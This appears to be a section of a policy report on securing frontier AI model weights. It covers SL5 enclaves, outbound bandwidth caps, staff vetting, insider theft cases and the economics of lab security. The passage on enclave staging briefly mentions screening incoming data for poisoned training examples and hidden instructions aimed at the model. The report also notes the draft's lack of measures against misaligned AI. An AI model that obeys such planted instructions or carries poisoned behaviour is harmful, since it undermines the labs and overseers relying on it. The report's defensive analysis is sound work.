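Thiergart and colleagues do not specify the size of the cap, because it depends on the size of the model and the threat. Suppose that a model's weights fill 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, and that an enclave can send out 1 megabit (a million bits) per second. A thief who controlled the whole connection would need 16 million seconds, or about 185 days, to copy the weights.

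The cap also limits legitimate use. The table assumes that each user receives 30 tokens a second and that each token takes 4 bytes. All its figures are illustrative.

| Cap per second | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Time to copy a version compressed to a quarter of the size | Users served at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit | 185 days | 46 days | About 1,000 |
| 10 megabits | 19 days | 4.6 days | About 10,000 |
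| 100 megabits | 44 hours | 11 hours | About 100,000 |
| 1,000 megabits | 4.4 hours | 67 minutes | About 1 million |

A cap on outgoing data that would delay a thief for months leaves enough capacity for a research staff but not for a popular commercial product. Automated research could also strain the cap, because AI agents produce far more text than people do. Thiergart and colleagues suggest keeping systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave and removing a model's working notes from its answers before the answers leave. The enclave could also send out only the plan of an experiment for a weaker model outside to carry out.

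A merger could weaken the protection that bandwidth caps provide. Suppose five labs each keep their own model in one enclave, with outgoing data capped at 1 megabit per second. A thief who breaks into one enclave needs 185 days to copy its model. If a merged project keeps the same model in five such enclaves, a thief who breaks into all of them can copy a different fifth from each and finish in 37 days. The project could restore the 185 days by cutting each cap to a fifth, but its five enclaves together could then send out no more data than a single lab's enclave.

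A cap on outbound bandwidth is nearly useless for protecting algorithmic secrets. At 1 megabit per second, a 100-kilobyte description of a training method can be sent out in less than a second. The upper security levels that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew up for such secrets therefore restrict researchers' travel and communication, in addition to requiring isolated, shielded facilities.

### What isolation costs in work

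The draft does not allow enclaves to connect directly and limits transfers between them. This makes it especially hard to train one model at several sites, because groups of chips repeatedly exchange corrections to the weights during training. Thiergart and colleagues mention a speculative alternative, a form of training by trial and error in which the sites would exchange their corrections once a day by courier. A courier carrying 2 terabytes a day would move as much data as a 185-megabit-per-second connection, but the sites would still exchange corrections only once a day. Current methods would probably need substantial changes to work at that pace.

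If a merged project built one very large facility to avoid this problem, it would need enough power and cooling there for all the chips, and a saboteur who disabled the building would stop the project's most important run. Closing the other sites would not always make sense, because they could still be useful for experiments or for running finished models.

Few researchers would want to live beside a remote data centre. In *Security*, a talk she gave as co-lead of the SL5 Task Force, Thiergart (2025) said it would be extremely hard to persuade frontier engineers to move to the desert. The draft allows offices in places such as San Francisco, but every room with access to the network has to meet the secure building standard. Two authorised people must be present at all times, and anyone without the highest grade of internal clearance needs an escort. According to *Take SCIFs, it's dangerous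 to go alone*, a forum post about outside auditors, people can do as they like inside such rooms but can't bring paper or flash drives in or out.

Programming in these conditions is also slower. The draft prohibits interactive coding inside an enclave, so a researcher whose training run behaves strangely can't open a session on the machine and try a fix. The new code must be tested and signed first. Data from outside goes to a physically separate staging area, where automated tools look for poisoned training examples or hidden instructions to the model. Suspicious items go into quarantine, and people review all of them or a sample. A lab that regularly collects new text, code or scientific data would have to do this for every batch.

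Customers can't reach a model on this network, because it has no publicly accessible parts. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart listed as an open question whether a lab could continue inference (running a finished model to answer requests) under SL5. A lab could sell older or weaker models from ordinary data centres and keep its best one isolated, but it would lose the income its best model could earn. If it sold access to that model anyway, a thief could try to steal the copy that serves customers instead of the one in the protected building.

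A state-backed project can keep its best model off the market for a year because it runs on public money, while a company with competitors and investors may not survive that long. This advantage doesn't come from economies of scale, and a government could get the same result with several labs by compensating them for the delay or requiring all of them to wait. Under any of these arrangements, the public couldn't use the model during the delay.

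*Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a forum post addressed to a lab's chief information security officer, argues that a rushed move to an isolated network would hurt productivity more than an early one. This is an opinion without data behind it, but it fits the task force's strategy, which is to do all the slow preparation in advance so that a lab can switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

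### What the draft standard leaves open

Thiergart and colleagues openly acknowledge gaps in what they know. Some are ordinary engineering choices, such as the exact bandwidth cap, how much shielding a rack needs, and whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, but others could change the whole design.

The authors don't know whether anyone can secure a long-distance connection against the most capable states, even with several encryption devices in a row. If nobody can, dividing the work between sites becomes even harder. They also think the best available tools for detecting poisoned data are insufficient against sophisticated attackers, so such data could get through the staging area. This weakness matters more for sabotage than for theft. The current version has no measures designed specifically for misaligned AI (models that pursue goals their developers did not intend),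 although many of the defences against states would also help there.

It is also unsettled who should certify the buildings. The draft lets a lab's own chief security officer do it, whereas the government accredits secure rooms for intelligence work. The draft leaves open whether self-certification gives any meaningful assurance. A company under pressure to open a new data centre has a reason to approve its own building. A single project could have the same problem if the agency responsible for its progress also inspected its security.

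### Whether only one project could afford it

Nevo thinks that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars and are unlikely to be built without US government support. This cost is a weaker argument for a single project than it may seem, because technology companies already spend far more. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to figures the *Financial Times* compiled after their first-quarter results.

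As an illustration, if an SL5 site cost $40 billion and five labs each built one over four years, the total would be $200 billion, or $50 billion a year. That is about 7 percent of what the four companies planned to spend in 2026. It overstates the cost of security, because the labs would have bought most of the chips and power equipment anyway. If security accounted for 30 percent of the total, the extra spending would be $15 billion a year, or about 2 percent of the four companies' planned spending.

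The money is unevenly distributed, however. Alphabet and Meta develop frontier models themselves and could pay for a site from their own budgets. OpenAI and Anthropic rely on outside investors and rent much of their computing power, so they would also need the data centres' owners to agree to rebuild them. A small lab might not be able to afford a site at all. In the same invented example, each lab pays $10 billion a year, which is 20 percent of revenue for a lab that earns $50 billion and twice the revenue of one that earns $5 billion. A small lab could build a smaller site, but it would still have to pay for the design, the vetting system and the guards.

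Cost alone would therefore not limit SL5 to one project, though it might limit SL5 to a handful. If the labs that couldn't afford it had models nearly as good as the leaders', a thief could steal from them instead.

Nevo expects even companies that can afford strong security to invest too little in it, because they suffer only part of the harm from an attack. For instance, if a foreign state plants a backdoor in a model for use in a future war, the company's peacetime profits don't change. He thinks competition also discourages spending. Both problems make companies less willing to pay for security, and governments have several ways to change that without merging companies.

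Time may be a tighter limit than money, because a lab can't add secure buildings at short notice. Nevo proposes starting with a feasibility study, then building small pilot facilities that can run finished models but can't do large training runs. Engineers would solve the design problems there before starting on a full-scale site. In an emergency, the pilot facilities could also house a model that turned out to be dangerous or strategically important after training. According to MATS's *Guy*, a profile of a task-force researcher on an AI safety training programme's website, the task force is already building mock SL5 data centres with frontier labs and is aiming for 2028.

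A merger might shorten the wait for specialist builders and shielding, because one project would order one set of buildings instead of five, but it would not speed up construction itself. Combining the labs would also take time out of the same few years. If a government started a merger in 2027, arguments about who should run the secure buildings could easily delay work on them.

Getting secure chips also takes years. Manufacturers have to build in security features before sending a design to the factory, so a lab that asks later must wait for a later generation of chips. Thiergart and colleagues found that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a protected part of the host computer's processor to isolate memory and verify code, whereas SL5 requires the AI chip to do this itself. Commercial chipmakers also don't usually promise that their chips will withstand physical attacks. FAI adds that customers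 have little leverage because there are so few suppliers.

A merged project might get more attention from Nvidia as one very large customer, but separate labs could also agree on common requirements and present them together. A lab may also be able to partly reduce its reliance on manufacturers by restricting a chip to bundles of operations that the lab has checked for leaks, though this would make the software more complicated.

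Legal restrictions are the hardest limit for a private lab to overcome, because it can't buy some security technology without official permission. Only the government and its contractors can buy the highest grade of encryption equipment certified by the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, or use the US programme of trusted chip factories. However, a government can make several labs its contractors. Nevo notes that the government has also withheld some anti-tamper technology because it is sensitive, and he recommends licensing or releasing more of it.

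Nevo's plan combines public and private roles. The government would own the facilities, and partnerships like those that run the US national laboratories would operate them. His plan doesn't depend on the AI labs merging.

### Whether state-grade isolation holds

States have a mixed record of making isolation work, though advocates of a single project often assume that a state could do so once it took charge. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, reached machines at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz that had no connection to the internet. In the usual account, infected USB drives carried it across the air gap. It changed the speed of the centrifuges while their operators saw normal readings, and it may have destroyed about a thousand of them. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel.

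Isolation is likely to work better against theft than against sabotage. The worm that sabotaged Natanz only had to get in, while a thief who wants a model's weights also has to get terabytes of data out, past the air gap and the bandwidth cap. An AI cluster needs a steady supply of code and training data, any of which could carry malware in, as the infected USB drive did. The rule that only signed programs may run would block most malicious software, but Stuxnet's makers had signed parts of the worm with stolen certificates, so a lab has to guard its signing keys as carefully as its weights.

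In June 2026 an anonymous US official told the Associated Press that Mythos, an Anthropic model, had found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government systems during a joint test with US intelligence agencies. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says* reports that the model found some of them within hours, though the official said this did not mean it could exploit them that quickly. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment, and CNA's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, AP reports* notes that Reuters could not immediately verify the story.

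Senator Mark Warner had made a much stronger claim at a hearing on 11 June, saying that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA. The remark spread online as a story that Anthropic's AI had hacked the agency. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* reports that Shashank Joshi, the defence editor of *The Economist*, replied that he had quoted Warner accurately but that the line had lost its context. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached almost all NSA classified systems* adds that the test was an authorised exercise in which the model worked alongside other tools.

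The official's narrower account is safer to rely on, because Warner was relaying a private briefing and finding a flaw falls far short of breaking in. Even the official's account doesn't show an AI crossing an air gap from outside. If the testers connected Mythos to the networks, as testers often do, they measured the quality of the software behind the gap, not the gap itself.

The result still weakens the argument that classified networks prove a state can protect an AI project. The networks' software apparently contained serious weaknesses that their owners had not found, and an intruder who crossed the air gap with a USB drive or a bribed employee could have exploited them. The SL5 enclaves partly address this problem by holding as little software as possible, which leaves less code that could contain flaws. This is hard to achieve in an industry where, by Nevo's account, a leading lab's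 code can run to billions of lines.

Testing with AI also helps defenders, who can repair the flaws it finds. But Nevo warns that attackers may adopt new AI tools faster, since defenders have to evaluate, approve and install each change. An isolated network adds to the delay, because every repair must be screened, tested and signed before it reaches the enclave.

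## Cleared staff and counterintelligence

An isolated network keeps outsiders away from the weights, but people still have to build and run it. An engineer who approves code for a weight enclave could approve malicious code, and researchers could leak algorithmic secrets from memory. Governments guard against such insiders by vetting people before giving them access, checking on them afterwards and prosecuting those who betray secrets. They also use counterintelligence to find and stop foreign spies. A state-backed single project would presumably get both protections, while private labs now get only part of them.

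### What a clearance involves

A security clearance is the US government's decision that a person may see classified information up to a certain level. The highest level is Top Secret. According to RAND, an agency must sponsor the applicant, and the applicant must need the information for official duties. A lab therefore can't clear its own staff, though the government does clear employees of private defence contractors.

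Applicants for a security clearance fill in a long questionnaire, the SF-86. Investigators may then look into their jobs, finances, foreign contacts, travel, drug use and any crimes, and interview employers, neighbours, friends and relatives. Homeland Security Newswire's *Security Clearances Don't Determine Whom a President Can Trust*, written by a former intelligence executive, adds that the CIA gives its applicants a polygraph test. Officials called adjudicators weigh the findings and decide whether to grant the clearance.

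Investigators used to recheck each cleared person about every five years, but the government now relies on continuous vetting, in which computers search criminal, financial and other records for new information. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out most federal background checks, stopped offering the periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026.

People with clearances have to report foreign travel and many foreign contacts, and they sign a lifelong secrecy agreement. Deliberately disclosing defence secrets can bring ten years in prison for each offence, and passing them to a foreign government can bring a life sentence. Lying on the clearance questionnaire is also a crime.

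Clearance fees are small for a frontier lab. DCSA (2025) set a price of $6,240 for the most thorough standard investigation and the decision that follows, and about $95 a year for continuous vetting. Clearing 1,000 researchers would cost about $6.2 million.

Waiting for clearances costs much more than the fees. ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site for people with clearances, reports that a first Top Secret clearance for a contractor's employee takes 243 days on average: 20 to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to decide. In a hypothetical case where 1,000 researchers each earned $1 million a year and could do no useful work while they waited, their employer would pay them about $670 million, more than 100 times the fees.

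Few employers would leave staff idle for that long, and the government often lets people start early, after a preliminary decision. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) puts that decision at about 24 days for a high-risk position. But a lab that did this for its most sensitive jobs would be trusting people before their investigations were finished.

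The wait may also be getting shorter. The council's figure for high-risk positions across the government fell from 220 days in the third quarter of 2025 to a projected 146 in the second quarter of 2026, still above the target of 75. These figures leave out the slowest tenth of cases, so they can't be compared directly with the 243 days. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes a DCSA official who wants AI to make many small decisions and then bring the result to a person. But the number of unfinished cases at DCSA grew from 101,000 to 121,000 in one quarter of 2026.

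### What a private employer can copy

In the draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues sort every job into one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary office access to custody of the weights. They call the scheme the "strongest feasible private-sector approximation" of government clearances. The table compares the two systems. Its entries on sanctions are general legal background and do not come from the draft.

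| | Top Secret clearance | Private scheme in the SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | SF-86 | A "Private SF-86" at every level |
| Records searched | Public records and government files | Only what a private employer may lawfully see |
| Interviews | Applicant, employers, neighbours, friends, relatives | Applicant and references, at levels 4 and 5 |
| Later checks | Continuous vetting | Monitoring that increases with the level, and new screening every 18 months at level 1 and every 13 months at level 5 |
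| Duties | Reporting of foreign contacts and travel, lifelong secrecy | Secrecy agreement at every level, reporting of foreign contacts from level 3, notice of travel from level 4, restrictions after leaving at level 5 |
| Main sanctions | Loss of clearance, prison | Dismissal, lawsuits, prosecution for theft of trade secrets |

A private employer can copy the questionnaire and most of the interviews. It can also watch what people do on its own systems more closely than the government watches most clearance holders. The records are much harder for it to get. DCSA's price list offers a search of FBI investigation files for $24, a search of the Treasury's financial crime records for $10 and an Interpol search for $6. But its customers must have an interagency agreement, which only a government body can sign, so a lab can't buy these searches.

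Employment law also limits how employers can vet staff. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* describes a California law on background checks by outside firms. The employer must disclose what the check will cover, get written permission and let the person request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the US Senate that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because investigators don't want to show a suspected spy what they have found. Federal law also bars most private employers from using lie detectors to screen staff.

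Thiergart and colleagues don't claim their scheme would be enough for SL5. They ask whether labs will need government help through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers. They also leave open how to screen people who are not US citizens and how much monitoring California and Illinois privacy laws would allow.

These gaps can be filled without merging the labs. Nevo suggests exceptions to employment law, for which the rules for civilian nuclear plants are a precedent. Just Security suggests that the government could run the sensitive checks itself and give the lab only a recommendation about access. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form security partnerships with willing AI companies, which could include help with vetting. If the agencies follow through, five separate labs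 could have much better vetting.

### Counterintelligence for one lab or five

Vetting is meant to identify people who might betray a lab, and counterintelligence also covers the foreign officers who try to recruit them. A company can notice odd behaviour in its own offices, but only a state can tap a foreign embassy's phones, recruit a source inside a foreign intelligence service, get a search warrant or make arrests. A state may learn that a foreign service has picked out an engineer before the engineer knows.

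*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) drew on the views of more than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and elsewhere. It concludes that labs face state threats beyond what any one company can handle, and it calls for the government to share classified intelligence about them. Several of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security services to labs, but this recommendation would not obviously benefit the company. Nevo asks for regular and emergency warnings, faster clearances for the key industry staff who would receive the warnings, and a clear procedure for employees who are threatened or notice something suspicious.

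The FBI's arrest of an OpenAI engineer on 9 October 2026 gives some idea of how this works with a private lab. *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that, according to the criminal complaint, staff found an audio recorder around 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Prosecutors believe that Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025, had installed it two days earlier. They say he had asked an internal tool where executives worked and met, and that a chatbot account linked to his spouse had asked how to build, hide and remotely access a recorder.

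These are allegations, and he is charged with intercepting conversations, not with spying for a foreign state. OpenAI dismissed him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data, according to Geo News' *FBI arrests Saudi national working at OpenAI over covert recording device* (2026). This is only partly reassuring, because people in the room often discussed unpublished research and technical progress, and an overheard idea could be valuable even without any files.

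OpenAI's staff found the device, and the FBI made the arrest about nine days later. FBI director Kash Patel called protecting such technology one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities. So a private lab can already get an investigation and an arrest. The published accounts give no sign that the state had warned OpenAI beforehand, and advance warning is the kind of state help that labs find hardest to replace.

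Whether the government could serve five labs as well as one depends on the service. Sending a warning to five labs takes little more work than sending it to one. The work of vetting and investigation depends mainly on how many people need checking. If five labs together had 10,000 employees to clear, they would add about 8 percent to DCSA's stock of 121,000 cases. A merged project with the same staff would add the same number.

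Some counterintelligence work grows with the number of labs, because investigators have to learn each company's systems and build relationships with its security team. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the FBI assigns 60 agents to AI and that liaison with each lab occupies five of them. With five labs, 35 agents would be free to pursue spies, compared with 55 if there were one project. The difference matters if the total is fixed at 60, but adding 20 agents would remove it and would cost little compared with merging five companies.

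However, there are not many investigators. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, cites former FBI director Chris Wray's statement that the bureau opened a new China-related counterintelligence case every 12 hours, or about 730 a year. Arnold thinks this effort mostly catches spies after they have got in. He wants federal vetting and clearances for staff who work on the most dangerous models, but thinks a full programme like the Manhattan Project may not be necessary.

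Trust between intelligence agencies and AI companies is harder to increase than the number of cleared staff. A warning can reveal how an agency got its information, so the agency will want few people to see it. It may also hesitate to brief companies that have foreign investors and offices and often hire from one another. The companies would worry about handing files on their employees to the state, and might suspect it of warning a favoured rival first. A government would probably share more with a project it controlled. But secrecy depends on how many people receive the warning, and briefing ten people at each of five labs reveals it to no more people than briefing 50 inside one project.

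### The price in foreign talent

The US government normally gives security clearances only to its own citizens. In special cases it can allow a non-citizen limited access to classified information, but not to Top Secret information. These limits are a nuisance for most industries, but they could exclude a large part of the AI research workforce.

Just Security cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that about 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. That figure includes naturalised citizens and Americans who studied abroad, who can be eligible for a security clearance. In MacroPolo's talent tracker, about 38 percent of researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences had taken their first degree in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier. The tracker's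 figure covers researchers worldwide and is based on where they studied, not their nationality. The most relevant figure would be the share of the labs' own researchers who lack US citizenship, but the labs don't publish it.

Suppose, for illustration, that a project has 1,000 researchers, 50 of whom have access to the model weights, and that 40 percent of researchers would not get a security clearance. If the project requires clearances only for the 50 with access, it has to replace or reassign about 20 people. If it requires them for all researchers, it loses 400. The narrower rule can work if the project only needs to protect its weights, but protecting algorithmic secrets may require the broader one, because nearly every researcher knows some of them.

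Excluding people could also cause the leak it is meant to prevent. Those 400 researchers would leave with what they had learned, and some would look for similar work abroad. Just Security calls China the main alternative destination for such talent and notes that China recruits actively, including among top researchers with no ties to the country. A lifelong secrecy agreement is difficult to enforce against someone who has moved there.

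The United States came close to testing this in 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone, including its own foreign employees. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June. Nobody has published an estimate of how much work the company lost, and 18 days is too short to show whether researchers would have left for good.

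A less drastic option is the technology control plan, which defence contractors and chipmakers use to set out which employees may handle which controlled information. US arms export rules also let some companies screen foreign employees for close contacts with certain countries instead of judging them by nationality alone. A proposal in Just Security would copy this approach, with light checks for most staff and the strictest for the few who could move raw weights or switch off a model's safeguards. This would still leave hard cases, because the US government's policy is to refuse Chinese nationals licences for technical data on weapons, and a capable model might produce such data when asked a question.

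A government could impose citizenship rules on five labs or waive them at a single project, so the number of labs does not strictly determine how many researchers are excluded. In practice the two are linked, because a state that runs a project is more likely to classify all of it. A researcher who failed to get a clearance would then have no other frontier employer in the country, whereas with several labs at least some jobs might remain open.

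### Researchers who change employers

People who move between rival labs take know-how with them, which some see as a leak and others as a normal part of the job market. California law makes these moves hard to stop because it voids most non-compete agreements. A single project would end these moves within the country by leaving no rival to join, which its supporters can fairly count as an advantage.

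The size of the advantage depends on who is harmed. When a researcher moves from one American lab to another, the first lab loses its lead, but no foreign state has learned anything yet. The danger to the country is indirect, because two labs now hold the same idea and the second may be easier to steal from.

A merger also leaves other departures untouched. Suppose that five labs have 200 researchers each, that 10 percent leave every year, and that four out of five leavers join a rival lab. The merger stops 80 moves a year. The other 20 people still go to start-ups, universities or foreign companies, and the ones who go abroad were always the greater concern. If the new project then requires clearances and dismisses 400 non-citizens, it sends out as many people with fresh knowledge in one year as the other 20 would in two decades. (All of this is invented, and no good public count of moves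 between frontier labs seems to exist.)

Inside the merged project, ideas could spread without anyone changing jobs. A training method that 200 people knew at one lab could quickly spread to all 1,000 people in the project. If each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a spy in a given year, the chance that at least one spy knows the method rises from about 2 percent to about 9.5 percent. This comparison somewhat overstates the risk added by the merger, since good ideas would probably have spread through most of the labs within a few years anyway. The project could also keep its teams apart, but then it would lose much of the benefit of pooling their ideas.

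To restrain former employees, a government could classify the most important methods and require lifelong secrecy about them, whether there is one lab or several.

### Insiders with and without clearances

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, came to the United States in 2010, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and became a permanent resident in 2021. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the original indictment alleged that in May 2022 he started uploading confidential files about the chips, networking and software of Google's AI supercomputers to a personal account. Around that June, he was reportedly discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company. He later founded his own company in China, and prosecutors said that while he was there promoting it, an intern used his badge to make it look as if he was in the office. He was still at Google in December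 2023, some 19 months after the first upload, when he downloaded the material to his own computer.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions, ruling that the evidence could not prove that Ding "knew or intended" at the time that his actions would benefit the Chinese government (quoted in Mint, *500 secret AI files and a China startup*). Ding received a sentence of 12 months less a day on the remaining counts. The United States then imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities linked to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). He is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

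A background investigation in 2019 would probably not have stopped Ding, since his known dealings with Chinese companies began three years later. Continuous vetting and a duty to report foreign contacts would have had a better chance, although Ding had someone else use his badge and might not have reported his contacts honestly. Restricting access to the documents, a simpler measure, might also have worked. According to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026), his lawyers argued that a large number of Google employees and contractors could open many of the documents. The jury rejected this as a defence, but if it is accurate, Google's access rules were much too loose.

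The state has a clearer advantage in punishment. Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard who posted classified documents in an online chat group, received a 15-year prison sentence in 2024. Prosecutors didn't have to show that he meant to help a foreign government, and the espionage case against Ding failed on that point. If the government classified a lab's most important secrets, it could threaten thieves with similar sentences, whether the lab was a single project or one of five.

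Teixeira's case also shows how a clearance can fail. He held a Top Secret clearance, worked in computer support, and kept his access after supervisors caught him looking at intelligence he didn't need. Edward Snowden, who gave journalists many National Security Agency documents in 2013, was a contractor with a Top Secret clearance and a system administrator's privileges. As far as is publicly known, neither man was working for a foreign service when he took the documents, so an investigator looking only for foreign contacts would have found little. Tighter limits on what computer staff could open would probably have helped more in both cases than another clearance interview.

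Both were also US citizens, while Ding and Alfozan were foreign nationals with permanent residence. Mint reports that Amy Kremer, who chairs the campaign group Humans First, has called foreign staff at AI companies a national security threat. Two cases are weak evidence for that view. If 40 percent of a lab's staff were non-citizens and nationality made no difference to the risk, there would be a 16 percent chance that two random offenders were both non-citizens. A better reason for concern is that foreign intelligence services put pressure on people through relatives in their home countries.

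Clearance files are worth stealing. In 2015 the US government discovered that hackers, widely believed to be Chinese, had taken background investigation records on about 21.5 million people from the Office of Personnel Management. The records included questionnaires detailing debts, drug use and foreign relatives, which would help any intelligence service decide whom to approach and how. The Pentagon began building a replacement vetting system in 2016 and meant to finish it in 2019. According to EIN Presswire's *Hearing Wrap Up*, a GAO official told a congressional hearing that DCSA now expects to finish in 2027 or fiscal year 2028. Private vetting would carry the same risk, because each lab would have to protect its own collection of "Private SF-86" forms.

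Counts of known spy cases can't show whether companies or governments are better at keeping spies out. If one organisation has ten spies and catches a tenth of them each year, and another has two and catches half, both will announce one arrest a year, even though the first has five times as many spies. The number of famous leakers is tiny compared with the more than four million Americans who hold clearances, but nobody knows how many others were never caught.

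Individual cases are more useful for showing how insiders operate and how long they can go unnoticed. Ding went unnoticed at Google for 19 months, which is evidence about the company's monitoring regardless of how many others did the same. But the known cases are skewed towards people who made mistakes, such as leaving a recorder where a colleague could find it. Which cases come to light also depends on how hard the authorities look. The FBI now gives AI companies high priority, so arrests at the labs may well increase even if the amount of spying stays the same.

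## How competition affects what labs spend on security

People who say a lab cannot afford strong security may mean that it lacks the money, or that it would fall behind its rivals while it isolated its systems and restricted its staff. A subsidy solves the money problem but may do little for a lab that fears losing its lead.

Money is now the smaller obstacle for the largest labs. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. That would pay for two SL5 sites at the illustrative price of $40 billion each, although the company also needs the money for chips. Smaller labs may still be unable to afford one.

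Time is scarcer. On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. He considers this a substantial delay because the leading US labs are often only a few months apart, and he puts Chinese models 6 to 12 months behind American ones (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead over a domestic rival, but about 15 percent of a nine-month lead over a Chinese one. On these figures, most of the pressure comes from domestic rivals, which a merger would remove.

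### The choice between security and speed

Suppose two equally matched labs each choose between strict security, which slows research, and light security, which doesn't. Strict security saves a lab 3 points by preventing thefts and costs it 1 point in equipment and staff, for a net gain of 2. But if its rival chooses light security, the lab with strict security falls behind and loses 3 points. If both choose strict security, they slow down equally and neither falls behind.

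The table lists lab A's payoff first and lab B's second. The two right-hand columns differ in how much a lab with light security gains by getting ahead of one with strict security. All the numbers are invented.

| Lab A | Lab B | Pulling ahead is worth 3 | Pulling ahead is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Strict | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Strict | Light | −1, 3 | −1, 1 |
| Light | Strict | 3, −1 | 1, −1 |
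| Light | Light | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

When pulling ahead is worth 3, each lab does better with light security whatever the other does. It gets 3 instead of 2 against a strict rival, and 0 instead of −1 against a light one. In this prisoner's dilemma, both labs choose light security and get 0, although each would get 2 if both were strict. A fine of more than 1 point for light security would solve the problem. A promise from B would not, because A gains from light security even if it is certain that B will keep its word.

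When pulling ahead is worth only 1, the labs face a coordination problem, because each does best to match its rival's security, whether strict or light. Each lab will choose strict security if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same, so good evidence that the rival's security is strict could be enough to persuade it.

Let d be a lab's own net benefit from strict security, g its gain from pulling ahead, and l its loss from falling behind. If d is positive but smaller than both g and l, the labs face a prisoner's dilemma. If d is larger than g but smaller than l, they have a coordination problem. If d is larger than both, each lab chooses strict security whatever its rival does.

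The game the labs are playing depends largely on what they expect from winning. If customers mainly want a model that is close to the best, a small lead is worth little, and the labs may only need to coordinate. If a lab expects that the first company to automate AI research will stay ahead permanently, g is very large and the dilemma is severe.

Labs also choose between strict and lax security again with every new model. A lab could stay strict for as long as its rival did and loosen its own security if the rival loosened first, which can sustain strict security even in a prisoner's dilemma. But the lab would have to notice that its rival had loosened, which is hard because labs keep most details of their security secret.

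### When the harm falls on others

Both reasons Nevo gives for underinvestment fit this game. Harm that falls on others makes d smaller, and competition creates the loss l.

These problems interact. Suppose strict security prevents 10 points of harm, of which the lab would bear only 3. If the law made the lab pay for all 10, d would rise from 2 to 9, and the lab would choose strict security even with 3 points at stake in the race.

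Ending the race would not have the same effect on harm to others. If strict security cost 4 points, a project with no rivals that counted only its own losses would not adopt it, even though it would prevent 10 points of harm. A state-backed project might also count the public's losses, but a government can make private labs count them too.

Nevo's example of a wartime backdoor involves sabotage, and his argument is weaker for theft, because a thief who copies a model can also take the owner's customers. He also points out that the labs promised little in 2025. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI named no concrete security level even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. This is evidence of low ambition, but it doesn't show that competition caused it.

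The experts who criticised OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 were more explicit about competition. 世界新聞網's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高*, a Chinese-language account of the *Financial Times* story, reports Rosen's warning about lost competitiveness, a slower pace and a real economic cost. Neuberger's remedy is to require labs to do more, which suits a prisoner's dilemma because voluntary promises fail in one. The press accounts give no estimate of how much research would slow, which matters most for the size of l.

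### What Anthropic promises to do alone

Anthropic has revised its security commitments to account explicitly for its rivals. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) repeated a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, notes that SL4 became an industry-wide recommendation and that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause.

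The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is version 3.4, effective from 8 July. The table gives its main provisions on security.

| What a model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its current protections, called ASL-3 | Precautions against opportunistic theft of weights |
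| Replace scarce experts in developing new weapons of this kind | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses | Security roughly at SL4 |
| Automate AI research or dramatically speed it up | Complete ambitious security research projects; log all critical development work and search the logs for threats | Security roughly at SL4, and controls on insiders up to the chief executive |

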